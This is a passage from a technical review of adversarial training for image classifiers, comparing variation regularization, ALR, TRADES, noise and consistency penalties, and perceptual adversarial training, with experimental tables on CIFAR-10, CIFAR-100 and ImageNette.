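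The ℓ∞ search can move further than the ℓ2 search relative to the size of its ball. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, enough for a pixel to cross its whole permitted range of 16/255. Ten steps of 0.075 add up to 0.75, which is less than the ℓ2 ball's diameter of 1. On CIFAR-10, the uniform noise in step 1 of the algorithm has a typical ℓ2 length of 16, so the projection puts nearly every starting point on the surface of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so the starting point is usually about 0.71 from the target point. Ten steps can only just cover that distance, even if they all point straight at the target. The ℓ2 search is therefore more likely to underestimate variation.

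### Perceptual, spatial and colour attacks

For attacks based on the perceptual distance LPIPS, projection is expensive, so the search uses a penalty instead. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained models with Fast-LPA, a quicker version of their Lagrangian attack. Dai and colleagues replaced the classification loss in Fast-LPA with the distance between two sets of features and called the result Fast-LPV. With d for LPIPS distance and ε for its limit, the search maximizes

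‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ − τ · [ max(0, d(x₁, x) − ε) + max(0, d(x₂, x) − ε) ].

Both points start at the original image plus a little Gaussian noise. At step i of n, τ = 10^(i/n). In a ten-step search, τ rises from 1.26 to 10, so the penalty for exceeding the limit by 0.1 rises from 0.13 to 1. The points can exceed the limit at first, and this growing penalty then pulls them back.

The steps also get shorter. At step i, each point should move an LPIPS distance of η = ε·0.1^(i/n), which shrinks from 0.79ε to 0.1ε over ten steps. To convert this distance to a length in pixel space, the algorithm makes a trial move of length 0.1 along the gradient, measures the LPIPS distance it covers, and divides by 0.1 to get m. The actual move has length η/m.

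Fast-LPV has no final projection, so it can return a distance between two points that lie outside the threat model. This happens if the feature distance grows by more than 10 for each unit of LPIPS, because the increase in distance then outweighs the penalty for exceeding the limit, even at the last step. An ℓp search with correct projection can only underestimate variation, but Fast-LPV can also overestimate it.

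To compute variation over StAdv, Dai and colleagues search for two flow fields (sets of pixel displacements), u₁ and u₂, that maximize

‖h(u₁(x)) − h(u₂(x))‖₂ − τ · [ R(u₁) + R(u₂) ],

where u(x) is the image after the displacement and R is StAdv's smoothness penalty. For Recolor, u₁ and u₂ are colour mappings, and the search clips them after each step so that no colour moves further than the limit. In training with these two sources, they used ten steps, a bound of 0.03 for StAdv and 0.04 for Recolor, and at most 100 epochs.

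The same substitution works for any attack that uses gradients. In 2025, Dai and colleagues kept each attack's search and replaced only its classification loss with a feature distance. This let them compute penalties for the ImageNet-UA attacks as well, using a step size of one eighth of the attack's bound.

### Logits or earlier features

In the main 2022 experiments, Dai and colleagues applied the penalty to the logits. They also tried applying it to the features that enter the fully connected layers at the end of the network. To compare the two fairly, the table pairs the logit and feature models whose clean accuracies are closest to each other for each network and source attack. Union accuracy covers the source attack, StAdv, Recolor, ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 12/255.

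| Model and source | λ, logits | Clean | Union | λ, features | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0.75 | 84.78% | 10.58% | 5 | 84.75% | 10.83% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 79.36% | 8.28% | 1 | 79.72% | 7.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 84.82% | 3.42% | 1 | 84.27% | 7.59% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, ℓ∞ | 0.15 | 76.19% | 7.48% | 0.01 | 76.38% | 5.69% |
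| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0.75 | 85.83% | 4.28% | 1 | 86.29% | 1.45% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 78.01% | 31.82% | 0.1 | 78.09% | 29.30% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0.25 | 56.20% | 1.34% | 1 | 56.37% | 2.10% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 48.97% | 3.48% | 0.5 | 49.29% | 3.70% |

Every model in the table has a higher union accuracy than the same network trained without the penalty. Penalizing the logits works better than penalizing the features in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Over three runs of AT-VR on logits with ResNet-18, the standard deviation of union accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.83 points.

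The feature penalty usually needs a larger λ than the logit penalty, up to ten times larger in the table. The right λ depends on the scale of the distances it multiplies. If the typical distance between logits is five times the distance between features, the feature penalty needs about five times the λ to have the same weight. VGG-16 is an exception, with a feature λ of 0.01 and a logit λ of 0.15. A λ tuned for one layer or architecture is therefore a poor starting point for another.

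In the 2025 experiments, applying the penalty to the logits worked better than applying it to the features before the last layer. The penalty was ALR, which measures each altered image's distance from the clean image, and the model was a WideResNet-28-10 trained with ℓ2 attacks. With λ = 1 on the logits, clean accuracy was 89.43%, source accuracy was 69.84%, and union accuracy over ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and Recolor was 31.27%. With λ = 5 on the features, they were 83.70%, 63.10% and 20.16%. Because these results include only one λ for each layer, they don't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the penalty's strength.

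When the penalty applies to earlier features, the network can also lower it by shrinking those features and enlarging the weights after them, as described above. A defender who penalizes features should therefore limit the norm of the later weights, or at least record it during training.

### Cost, and searches of one step

AT-VR can take up to three times as long as adversarial training when both searches use the same number of steps. The difference comes from the number of passes, each of which runs one image forward through the network and computes the gradients. Ordinary adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs ten passes to find the altered image and one to update the weights, or 11 in all. AT-VR needs ten for the attack, 20 to move two points ten times each, and three to update the weights using all three altered images, for a total of 33.

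In 2022 Dai and colleagues tried to save time by using a single step in both the attack and the variation search. By the same count, their method takes six passes, about half as many as ordinary ten-step training without a penalty. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5.

| λ | Steps | Clean | Source | Source + StAdv | Source + Recolor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
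| 0 | 1 | 89.00% | 66.53% | 0.26% | 33.43% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 3 | 88.72% | 67.58% | 0.55% | 36.41% | 0.18% |
| 0 | 10 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 66.52% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 1 | 86.88% | 67.00% | 38.34% | 64.44% | 10.09% |
| 1 | 10 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 67.30% | 11.77% |

The one-step version kept most of the gain in union accuracy and lost less clean accuracy than the ten-step version. Three runs of the ten-step version averaged 11.58% union accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, so the one-step version is probably slightly worse on that measure. Without the penalty, one-step training had about half the accuracy under Recolor that ten-step training had, even though source accuracy was almost the same. Adding the penalty restored nearly all of the lost Recolor accuracy.

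Dai and colleagues found that one-step training did not work well with an ℓ∞ source. They attribute this to the attack, which becomes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) when it takes only one step. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Training on FGSM can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the one-step attack but loses robustness to attacks with more steps.

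*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes that the collapse happens when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. A short calculation shows why concentration would matter. For a gradient g over n pixel values, the cosine of the angle between g and the FGSM step is

‖g‖₁ / ( √n · ‖g‖₂ ).

If all pixel values have gradients of equal size, the cosine of the angle between the ℓ∞ step and the gradient is 1, so the step follows the gradient exactly. If only 30 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have a gradient, and those gradients are equal in size, the cosine is about 0.1, so the step is almost at right angles to the gradient. An ℓ2 step always follows the gradient, which may be why a single step was enough for ℓ2.

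The proposed remedy chooses the norm of each step according to how concentrated the gradient is. It prevented the collapse in every configuration tested at 8/255, with 1.02 times the computation of FGSM training. With a noisy start and an extra consistency term, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. So one-step training can work for ℓ∞, although these experiments did not use a variation penalty.

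A simpler solution is to use fewer steps only for the penalty. In 2025 Dai and colleagues kept the ten-step attack but computed variation with one step, which takes 15 passes instead of 33. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.2. For the ℓ∞ source, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 6.34% to 18.98% and union accuracy over twelve attacks from 1.31% to 5.08%. Source accuracy rose slightly, from 50.98% to 51.53%, so there was no sign of catastrophic overfitting. For the ℓ2 source, union accuracy rose from 0.10% to 5.40%. This method is the best default for either source because it needs only about a third more computation than ordinary adversarial training and avoids the one-step attack that caused the overfitting.

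Measured training times are harder to interpret. The 2025 paper reports 8.35 hours without a penalty and 11.15 hours with one-step ALR, an increase of about a third. But another table in the same paper lists 8.68 and 17.17 hours for models with identical accuracies. The times also include training only up to the best epoch, so they depend on when that epoch came as well as on how long each step took.

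### How the computation goes wrong

A search with too few steps underestimates the distance, and training may then reduce variation only among the points that the short search reaches. Rerunning the search on a few hundred images with 100 steps and several random starts can reveal this problem. If the distance rises sharply, the penalty was computed from an underestimate. A second check needs no extra search, because the training code already has the clean image x and the adversarial example x′ from the attack. Both belong to S(x), so the true variation for that image is at least ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂, and a search that returns less than this has underestimated it.

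The classification attack can fail in the same way. In 2022, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten-step Recolor attacks without the penalty. Its accuracy was 86.62% against ten-step attacks and 39.11% against 100-step attacks. With the penalty at λ = 1, accuracy against 100-step attacks was 72.92%.

The search can't start if the two points have identical features, which happens when both start at the clean image or receive the same random noise. The gradient of v divides by v, so it is undefined at v = 0, and the code will return either an error value or a penalty of exactly zero. A related bug gives both points the same gradient, so they move together. In the linear example, x₂ would follow x₁ in step 1 and the feature distance would stay at 1.70 instead of rising to 3.37. Recording v at every step reveals both mistakes.

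Features that shrink in scale are harder to notice because the penalty falls as intended, but they can be recognized when variation drops and accuracy under attack stays the same. For a penalty on logits, one can check for this by dividing the variation by the average margin on clean images, since rescaling the logits doesn't change this ratio. If variation falls while the ratio stays level, the network is only shrinking its logits.

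Shrinking the features can also make the search less accurate. With the plain gradients in Algorithm 1, dividing the features by 100 makes every step 100 times shorter, so the points barely leave their starting positions and the measured variation falls by more than the true variation. Rescaling the gradients, or taking their signs for ℓ∞, prevents this. The searches for LPIPS and StAdv can have a similar problem even with rescaled gradients, because their τ doesn't shrink with the features. The constraint then gains weight relative to the feature distance and can keep both points closer to the original image than the threat model requires.

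## Choosing the form of the penalty

Variation regularization (VR) finds the two altered copies of an image whose features are furthest apart and penalizes the distance between those features. Several other penalties also encourage a network to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but they compare different points, find the points differently or use another distance.

### Eight penalties

In the table, h(x) denotes the logits and p(x) the softmax probabilities. The last column gives the number of passes per image, counted as before, with a ten-step attack. Ordinary adversarial training takes 11 passes.

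| Penalty | Value for one image x | How training finds the points | Does the search use the label? | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR | max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ | Gradient search with two moving points | No | 15 with one search step, 33 with ten |
| Adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR) | max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ | Gradient search with one moving point | No | 14 with one search step, 23 with ten |
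| Adversarial logit pairing | ‖h(x*) − h(x)‖₂ | x* comes from the classification attack | Yes | 12 |
| TRADES | max over x′ in S(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) | Gradient search with one moving point | No | 12 |
| Uniform noise | ‖h(x + u) − h(x)‖₂ | Each value of u is random between −σ and σ | No search | 13 |
| Gaussian noise | ‖h(x + u) − h(x)‖₂ | Each value of u is normal with standard deviation σ | No search | 13 |
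| Manifold regularization | ‖h(x + q) − h(x − q)‖₂², plus a second term | Each value of q is ε or −ε at random | No search | 3, with no attack |
| Consistency regularization | JS(p(T₁(x) + δ₁), p(T₂(x) + δ₂)) | A classification attack on each of two augmented copies | Yes | 22 |

Dai and colleagues introduced ALR in 2025. ALR fixes one of VR's two points at the clean image, so its value is the displacement from Theorem 3.1. They proposed the two noise penalties as approximations to ALR that take less computation.

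Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, also compares the logits of an altered image with those of the clean one. But it uses the altered image with the highest classification loss, which may not be the one with the most distant logits, so its value never exceeds ALR's. Stronger attacks later defeated networks trained with logit pairing.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the ℓ2 distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

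KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) = Σ_k p_k(x) · log( p_k(x) / p_k(x′) ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. TRADES also trains on the classification loss of the clean image, where ordinary adversarial training uses the altered one. The label enters only through that clean loss.

Jin and Rinard's manifold regularization (2020) compares two points on opposite sides of the image in input space. Dai and colleagues describe its second term as counting the ReLU units that are on at one point and off at the other. Jin and Rinard added both terms to ordinary training, without an attack, and reported robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and to Wasserstein attacks, which move brightness between pixels.

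Tack, Yu and colleagues, in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), make two randomly augmented copies of each image, T₁(x) and T₂(x), using operations such as cropping, flipping and blanking out a patch. They attack each copy separately and penalize the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) between the model's predicted probabilities for the two attacked copies. JS is a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds log 2. They divide the logits by 0.5 before the softmax to sharpen the probabilities. The attacked copies can lie far outside S(x), because a flipped photograph is far from the original in any ℓp distance.

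### What the choice of points and distance changes

The linear extractor h(a, b) = (4a, 3b) shows how the penalties differ on a single input. As before, its two features are the logits of two classes, the input (1, 0) belongs to the first class, and the source is an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

| Penalty | Points compared | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | (0.6, 0.3) and (1, 0) | 1.84 |
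| ALR | (0.5, 0) or (1.5, 0), and (1, 0) | 2 |
| VR | (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) | 4 |
| TRADES | (0.6, 0.3) and (1, 0) | 0.14 |

The classification attack moves to (0.6, 0.3), where the margin falls from 4 to 1.5. Two points tie under ALR, and one of them, (1.5, 0), raises the margin to 6, which increases confidence in the correct answer. VR and ALR thus penalize movement that does no harm under this attack. This leaves less freedom to fit the data, but a defender who doesn't know the target can't tell in advance which movements will be harmless.

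TRADES penalizes such movement very little. The opposite step, to (1.4, −0.3), moves the logits as far as the attack but gives a divergence of only 0.03. The penalty is even smaller when the network is confident. If an attack raises the margin from 10 to 20 in a two-class problem, the logits move by at least 7.1 but the divergence is 0.0004.

A small logit distance does guarantee a small divergence. Nair's constant of 1/2 for the softmax function gives

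KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) ≤ ¼ ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂².

No such inequality holds in the other direction, so a network can have a low TRADES penalty and a large variation. TRADES therefore doesn't directly minimize the variation bound. Since the bound also counts harmless movement, this alone doesn't make TRADES the worse defence.

The noise penalties also differ from ALR in that they use random directions, which rarely coincide with the directions that move the logits. For a linear network with 3,072 inputs and ten logits, the root-mean-square distance that random noise moves the logits is at most √(10/3,072), or about 1/17.5, of the maximum distance that a perturbation of the same length can move them. The noise therefore has to be much longer than the attack's perturbation to have the same effect.

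The noise in the 2025 experiments may have been that long. Dai and colleagues give σ = 0.2 for Gaussian noise and σ = 2 for uniform noise, without a unit. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the Gaussian noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 11, or 22 times the source radius of 0.5. Uniform noise between −2 and 2 would obscure the picture on that scale. If the unit is 1/255, however, the uniform noise would have a length of only 0.25, which is inside the source ball. Anyone reusing these settings would need to check the scale in the code. In the experiments, raising σ, much like raising λ, increased union accuracy but lowered clean and source accuracy.

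### VR lies between ALR and twice ALR

For a fixed network and threat model S, let A be the ALR penalty and V the VR penalty, both averaged over the same images. Then

A ≤ V ≤ 2A.

The proof takes one image x at a time.

The clean image x belongs to S(x), so the pairs over which VR maximizes include x and the point in S(x) furthest from it in feature space. That pair gives ALR's value, so VR's maximum is at least as large.

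(2) For any two points x₁ and x₂ in S(x), the triangle inequality gives

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x)‖₂ + ‖h(x) − h(x₂)‖₂.

Each term on the right is at most ALR's value for this image, so VR's value is at most twice that.

(3) Averaging over the images preserves both inequalities.

ALR is the radius of the set of reachable features, measured from the clean image's features, and VR is the set's diameter. In the linear example, the clean features lie in the middle of the set, so V = 2A. The other extreme is V = A, which occurs for the single feature h(a) = max(0, a) at a = 0. An attack can raise this feature but not lower it, so the clean value is at one end of the reachable range.

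The inequality explains why the two penalties should behave alike. If training cuts ALR to a tenth of its value, VR must fall to a fifth or less. The training objectives are also close. With L for the adversarial loss,

L + λV ≤ L + 2λA ≤ L + 2λV.

ALR at strength 2λ therefore lies between VR at λ and VR at 2λ for every network. Doubling λ is a sensible starting point when switching from VR to ALR. The inequality doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, since VR at λ and VR at 2λ can produce different networks.

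It also provides a check on the code. The true values always obey A ≤ V ≤ 2A, but the measured ones come from searches that can fall short. A measured V below the measured A means that the two-point search missed a more distant pair, and a measured V above twice the measured A means that the ALR search stopped too early. (This assumes that both searches stay inside the threat model.)

### The twelve-attack comparison

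In 2025 Dai and colleagues compared four of the penalties on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. They trained on ten-step attacks, either ℓ2 of radius 0.5 or ℓ∞ of radius 8/255, and used a one-step search for VR and ALR. They then tested each network on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, using two of AutoAttack's four components, and on StAdv, Recolor and the eight ImageNet-UA attacks at medium strength.

| Source | Penalty | λ | Clean | Source | StAdv | Recolor | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
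|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 0 | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 33.69% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| ℓ2 | VR | 0.2 | 89.99% | 70.38% | 13.41% | 48.99% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| ℓ2 | ALR | 0.5 | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 51.04% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| ℓ2 | Uniform | 5 | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 60.22% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
| ℓ2 | Gaussian | 0.5 | 86.89% | 68.19% | 16.54% | 58.32% | 49.33% | 4.18% |
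| ℓ∞ | None | 0 | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 56.27% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| ℓ∞ | VR | 0.2 | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 62.12% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| ℓ∞ | ALR | 0.5 | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 61.02% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| ℓ∞ | Uniform | 5 | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 70.00% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
| ℓ∞ | Gaussian | 0.5 | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 70.49% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

VR and ALR perform almost identically, as the inequality suggests. Their union accuracies differ by 0.54 points for the ℓ2 source and 0.44 for the ℓ∞ source, and repeated runs of the same method in 2022 varied by about as much. The ratio of their strengths, 0.2 and 0.5, is also close to two. ALR is the simpler default because its search moves only one point. This reduces the number of passes only from 15 to 14 with a one-step search, but the reduction is considerable with ten steps.

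Uniform noise has the highest union accuracy for both sources. With the ℓ2 source, its lead over ALR is 0.29 points, too small to matter, and source accuracy falls by 3.36 points. With the ℓ∞ source, the lead is 2.84 points, but clean accuracy falls from 85.53% to 78.04%, and accuracy against the source attack, the only one certain to be relevant, falls from 50.98% to 40.59%. Each penalty appears at a single strength, so the table doesn't show whether a stronger ALR penalty would have gained as much union accuracy for similar losses in source and clean accuracy.

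Every penalty except VR with the ℓ2 source lowers accuracy by at least one percentage point under some attacks. The next table lists these losses.

| Source | VR | ALR | Uniform | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | Gabor 1.30, Kaleidoscope 1.25 | ℓ2 3.36, Glitch 2.70, ℓ∞ 1.97 | Glitch 3.31, ℓ2 1.83 |
| ℓ∞ | Glitch 4.22, Gabor 1.76, ℓ2 1.00 | Glitch 2.37, Elastic 1.18, ℓ2 1.15 | ℓ∞ 10.39, Glitch 8.86, Snow 3.39, Gabor 1.88, Elastic 1.79, Kaleidoscope 1.01 | Glitch 5.21, ℓ∞ 4.86, Kaleidoscope 1.23 |

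Glitch appears most often, probably because it is the weakest attack in the set. The unpenalized ℓ∞-trained network already classifies 75.94% of images correctly under Glitch, so there is little robustness to gain, and accuracy under Glitch tends to fall when clean accuracy falls. For example, uniform noise lowers this network's clean accuracy by 7.49 points and its accuracy under Glitch by 8.86 points.

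### ALR on four attacks, and why the union of twelve is lower

Dai and colleagues report much larger gains from ALR when the test contains only the ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and Recolor attacks. The table gives accuracy without and with ALR. The penalty strength is 1 in the first row and 0.5 in the others. The CIFAR networks are WideResNet-28-10s. The ImageNette networks are ResNet-18s, and the ℓ2 radius for them is 1.

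| Data set and source | Clean | Source | StAdv | Union of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.17% → 89.43% | 69.70% → 69.84% | 2.08% → 48.23% | 1.24% → 31.27% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 85.93% → 83.18% | 51.44% → 51.49% | 14.87% → 34.78% | 11.90% → 29.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 67.75% → 63.53% | 41.65% → 42.88% | 4.21% → 6.16% | 2.34% → 4.37% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 60.95% → 55.36% | 27.61% → 28.01% | 9.92% → 11.25% | 7.45% → 8.62% |
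| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 90.22% → 89.76% | 83.95% → 84.41% | 10.65% → 28.23% | 3.16% → 18.01% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 82.52% → 81.52% | 56.94% → 59.62% | 61.32% → 60.51% | 50.32% → 52.92% |

In the first row, the penalty lowers clean accuracy by 1.74 points and raises union accuracy by 30 points, without reducing source accuracy. The trade-off is worse in the other rows. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowers clean accuracy by four to six points and raises union accuracy by one or two. On ImageNette with the ℓ∞ source, there was little room for improvement because the unpenalized network was already robust to StAdv.

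The paper gives two conflicting pairs of training times for the networks in the first row. The pair with the smaller increase, about a third, is closer to the 27% predicted from the number of passes.

The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network with ALR seems to appear in both comparisons, with the same clean accuracy and almost the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracies. Its union accuracy is 29.87% over four attacks and 5.52% over twelve, so the larger set of attacks seems to explain why the union accuracy over twelve is so much lower.

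Part of the difference comes from StAdv. This network's accuracy under StAdv is 34.78% in the four-attack test and 19.50% in the twelve-attack test. The paper gives the same bound and number of steps for both, so the reason is unclear, but union accuracy in the larger test could not have exceeded 19.50%. The remaining fall, from 19.50% to 5.52%, comes from images that the network classifies correctly under StAdv but misclassifies under at least one other attack. Its accuracy under Pixel alone is 22.78%.

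The ℓ2-trained networks also differ in penalty strength. Accuracy under StAdv is 17.44% with λ = 0.5 in the twelve-attack test and 48.23% with λ = 1 in the four-attack test.

But a stronger penalty might not raise the union of twelve by much, because ALR does little against most of the eight added attacks. With the ℓ2 source and λ = 0.5, it raises accuracy by 17 points under both StAdv and Recolor, but by only 7.5 under Pixel and 4.1 under Snow, and it lowers accuracy under Kaleidoscope. The network's accuracy is between 22% and 29% under each of these last three attacks. Reducing how much the logits move within a small ℓ2 ball evidently does little to limit how far such large, structured changes can move them.

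### Penalties when the defender adds a new attack

A defender who learns of a new attack after training can fine-tune the network on it, but this tends to reduce robustness to earlier attacks. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network on StAdv alone for ten epochs, and its ℓ2 accuracy fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. With ALR in both the original training and the fine-tuning, ℓ2 accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%.

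They also fine-tuned on a growing list of attacks, using a schedule from Croce and Hein that trains each batch on one attack and picks attacks with high recent loss more often. Once the list had grown from ℓ2 to include StAdv, ℓ∞ and Recolor, union accuracy over the four was 34.92% with ALR and 29.44% without. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure gave lower accuracy with ALR (8.11%) than without it (10.57%).

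The choice between noise and a search matters more in fine-tuning than in the original training. On ImageNette, Dai and colleagues took networks trained without a penalty and fine-tuned them on 144 pairs of an old and a new attack. ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs, by 7.85 points for ℓ2 followed by Snow and 8.66 for StAdv followed by Kaleidoscope. VR also helped, but less consistently. Uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs. They attribute this to noise penalties sacrificing accuracy on the attacks used in training, which during fine-tuning include both attacks in the pair. Using noise to save compute is therefore reasonable only in the original training.

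### TRADES on larger ℓp balls

TRADES and VR can be combined because TRADES supplies the part of the objective that teaches the network to classify, and VR adds a penalty on feature distance. Dai and colleagues also trained this combination in 2022. Any gain from adding VR has to be measured against the results of TRADES alone.

Tack and colleagues report results for TRADES alone. They trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 and tested it with 100-step PGD on other ℓp balls.

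| Test | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | Ordinary + consistency | TRADES + consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.57% | 82.87% | 86.45% | 83.63% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 (source) | 44.86% | 50.83% | 56.38% | 54.89% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 19.23% | 24.17% | 23.47% | 26.52% |
| ℓ2, 300/255 | 25.68% | 28.94% | 36.87% | 39.16% |
| ℓ1, 4000/255 | 36.85% | 29.58% | 50.79% | 48.32% |

TRADES alone gains 4.94 points on the larger ℓ∞ ball and 3.26 on the ℓ2 ball, but loses 7.27 on the ℓ1 ball. Its gain on the larger ℓ∞ ball is smaller than its 5.97-point gain on the source, so doubling the radius lowers accuracy by slightly more than before (26.66 points instead of 25.63).

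In 2022, VR had a different effect on an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A penalty of λ = 0.5 raised source accuracy by only 1.37 points, from 47.47% to 48.84%, but raised accuracy at 12/255 by 5.60 points, from 28.09% to 33.69%. The loss between the two radii therefore shrank from 19.38 points to 15.15. Clean accuracy fell by almost ten points, and accuracy against the source attack and ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 together fell slightly, from 24.94% to 24.38%. The two papers use different radii and attacks, so these figures don't show how much of VR's gain TRADES would achieve by itself. They do show that TRADES can gain about five points on a larger ℓ∞ ball without a variation penalty. A defender who already uses TRADES should therefore compare it with TRADES plus VR at the same radii and under the same attacks.

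Early stopping also affects this comparison. Tack and colleagues tested the networks after the last epoch, when the ordinary one had begun to overfit and had lost robustness on test images. Under AutoAttack at the source radius, TRADES leads by 5.89 points at the last epoch but by only 1.69 at each network's best epoch.

### How much of the consistency gain comes from the penalty

Most of the gains from consistency regularization in the same table are larger. On the ℓ1 ball, it adds 13.94 points to ordinary adversarial training and 18.74 to TRADES. Tack and colleagues also found higher accuracy on unseen ℓp attacks with CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. But their method changes both the training images and the penalty. The networks without the penalty were trained with only random crops and flips, while those with it were also trained with AutoAugment, a much more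 varied set of alterations.

A separate experiment on the source attack shows how much each change contributed. AutoAugment alone raised accuracy from 44.86% to 55.18%, and adding the penalty raised it to 56.38%, so the penalty accounts for 1.2 of the 11.5 points gained. Tack and colleagues don't separate the two effects for the unseen attacks, so most of those gains may also come from the augmentation.

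The experiment also tested which points the penalty should compare. Compared with AutoAugment alone, matching the predictions on two clean augmented copies of an image raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01% but lowered accuracy under attack from 55.18% to 53.11%. Attacking only one copy gave 53.20% accuracy under attack. The penalty improved robustness only when both copies were attacked. Tack and colleagues suggest that the direction of an attack carries information about the image, since in 77% of successful attacks the network's wrong answer was the incorrect class it had ranked highest on the clean image.

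## Choosing the source threat model

Training with a penalty on variation or displacement constrains the network only on images the source attack can reach. A defender who wants robustness on other images can enlarge the source threat model to cover more of the likely attacks, or keep it small and penalize how much features move within it.

If the source threat model contains the target, the attack is foreseen. Covering only part of the target can also help, because it can tighten the Hausdorff bound. A larger source raises the source loss, however, since the network has to classify more images correctly. The variation penalty doesn't change the source, but its benefit outside the source depends on an expansion function that the defender must assume.

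### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced with their LPIPS attacks, enlarges the source threat model. It is ordinary adversarial training on an LPIPS ball, with Fast-LPA as the attack. Either a fixed network, such as the older image classifier AlexNet, or the network being trained can measure the LPIPS distance. In the second case, the threat model changes during training.

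A slight warp or a uniform colour shift changes many pixels, so an ℓp ball has to be very large to contain it. Training on a ball that large works badly. Laidlaw and colleagues generated adversarial images on ImageNet-100 with ℓ2, ℓ∞, JPEG, StAdv and Recolor attacks. The ℓp distances from the originals differed widely between attacks, but the LPIPS distances were similar, so one moderate LPIPS radius can cover much of all five attacks.

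They also found that LPA succeeded on nearly every image on which ℓ2 or StAdv attacks succeeded. This is weaker evidence, because LPA succeeds on almost every image. Even their most robust ImageNet-100 classifier had only 2.4% accuracy under it. An attack this strong will succeed on most of the images that any other attack succeeds on, whether or not the two attacks produce similar altered images.

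On CIFAR-10, the source only partly contains the test attacks. Adversarial images from the four attacks had an average AlexNet LPIPS distance of 1.13, slightly outside the radius of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues used for training with AlexNet. But the stated radius understates the source that PAT trains on, because Fast-LPA has no final projection, so training images can also exceed the radius. Adding a projection to the self-measured version of PAT, at radius 0.5, lowered union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%.

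The table compares sources for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The tests use ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, ℓ2 attacks at radius 1, and StAdv and Recolor at their original bounds.

| Source | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Recolor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
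| Recolor | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, self-measured | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Both versions of PAT match or beat training on all four attacks, though they use none of those attacks and take about a quarter of the time. But the AlexNet version is 15 points less accurate than ℓ∞ training on clean images and 20 points less accurate under the ℓ∞ attack. PAT normally attacks only the training images that the network classifies correctly. Attacking every image raised the self-measured version's union accuracy to 26.8% but lowered its clean accuracy to 74.5%.

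### Adding the penalty to PAT

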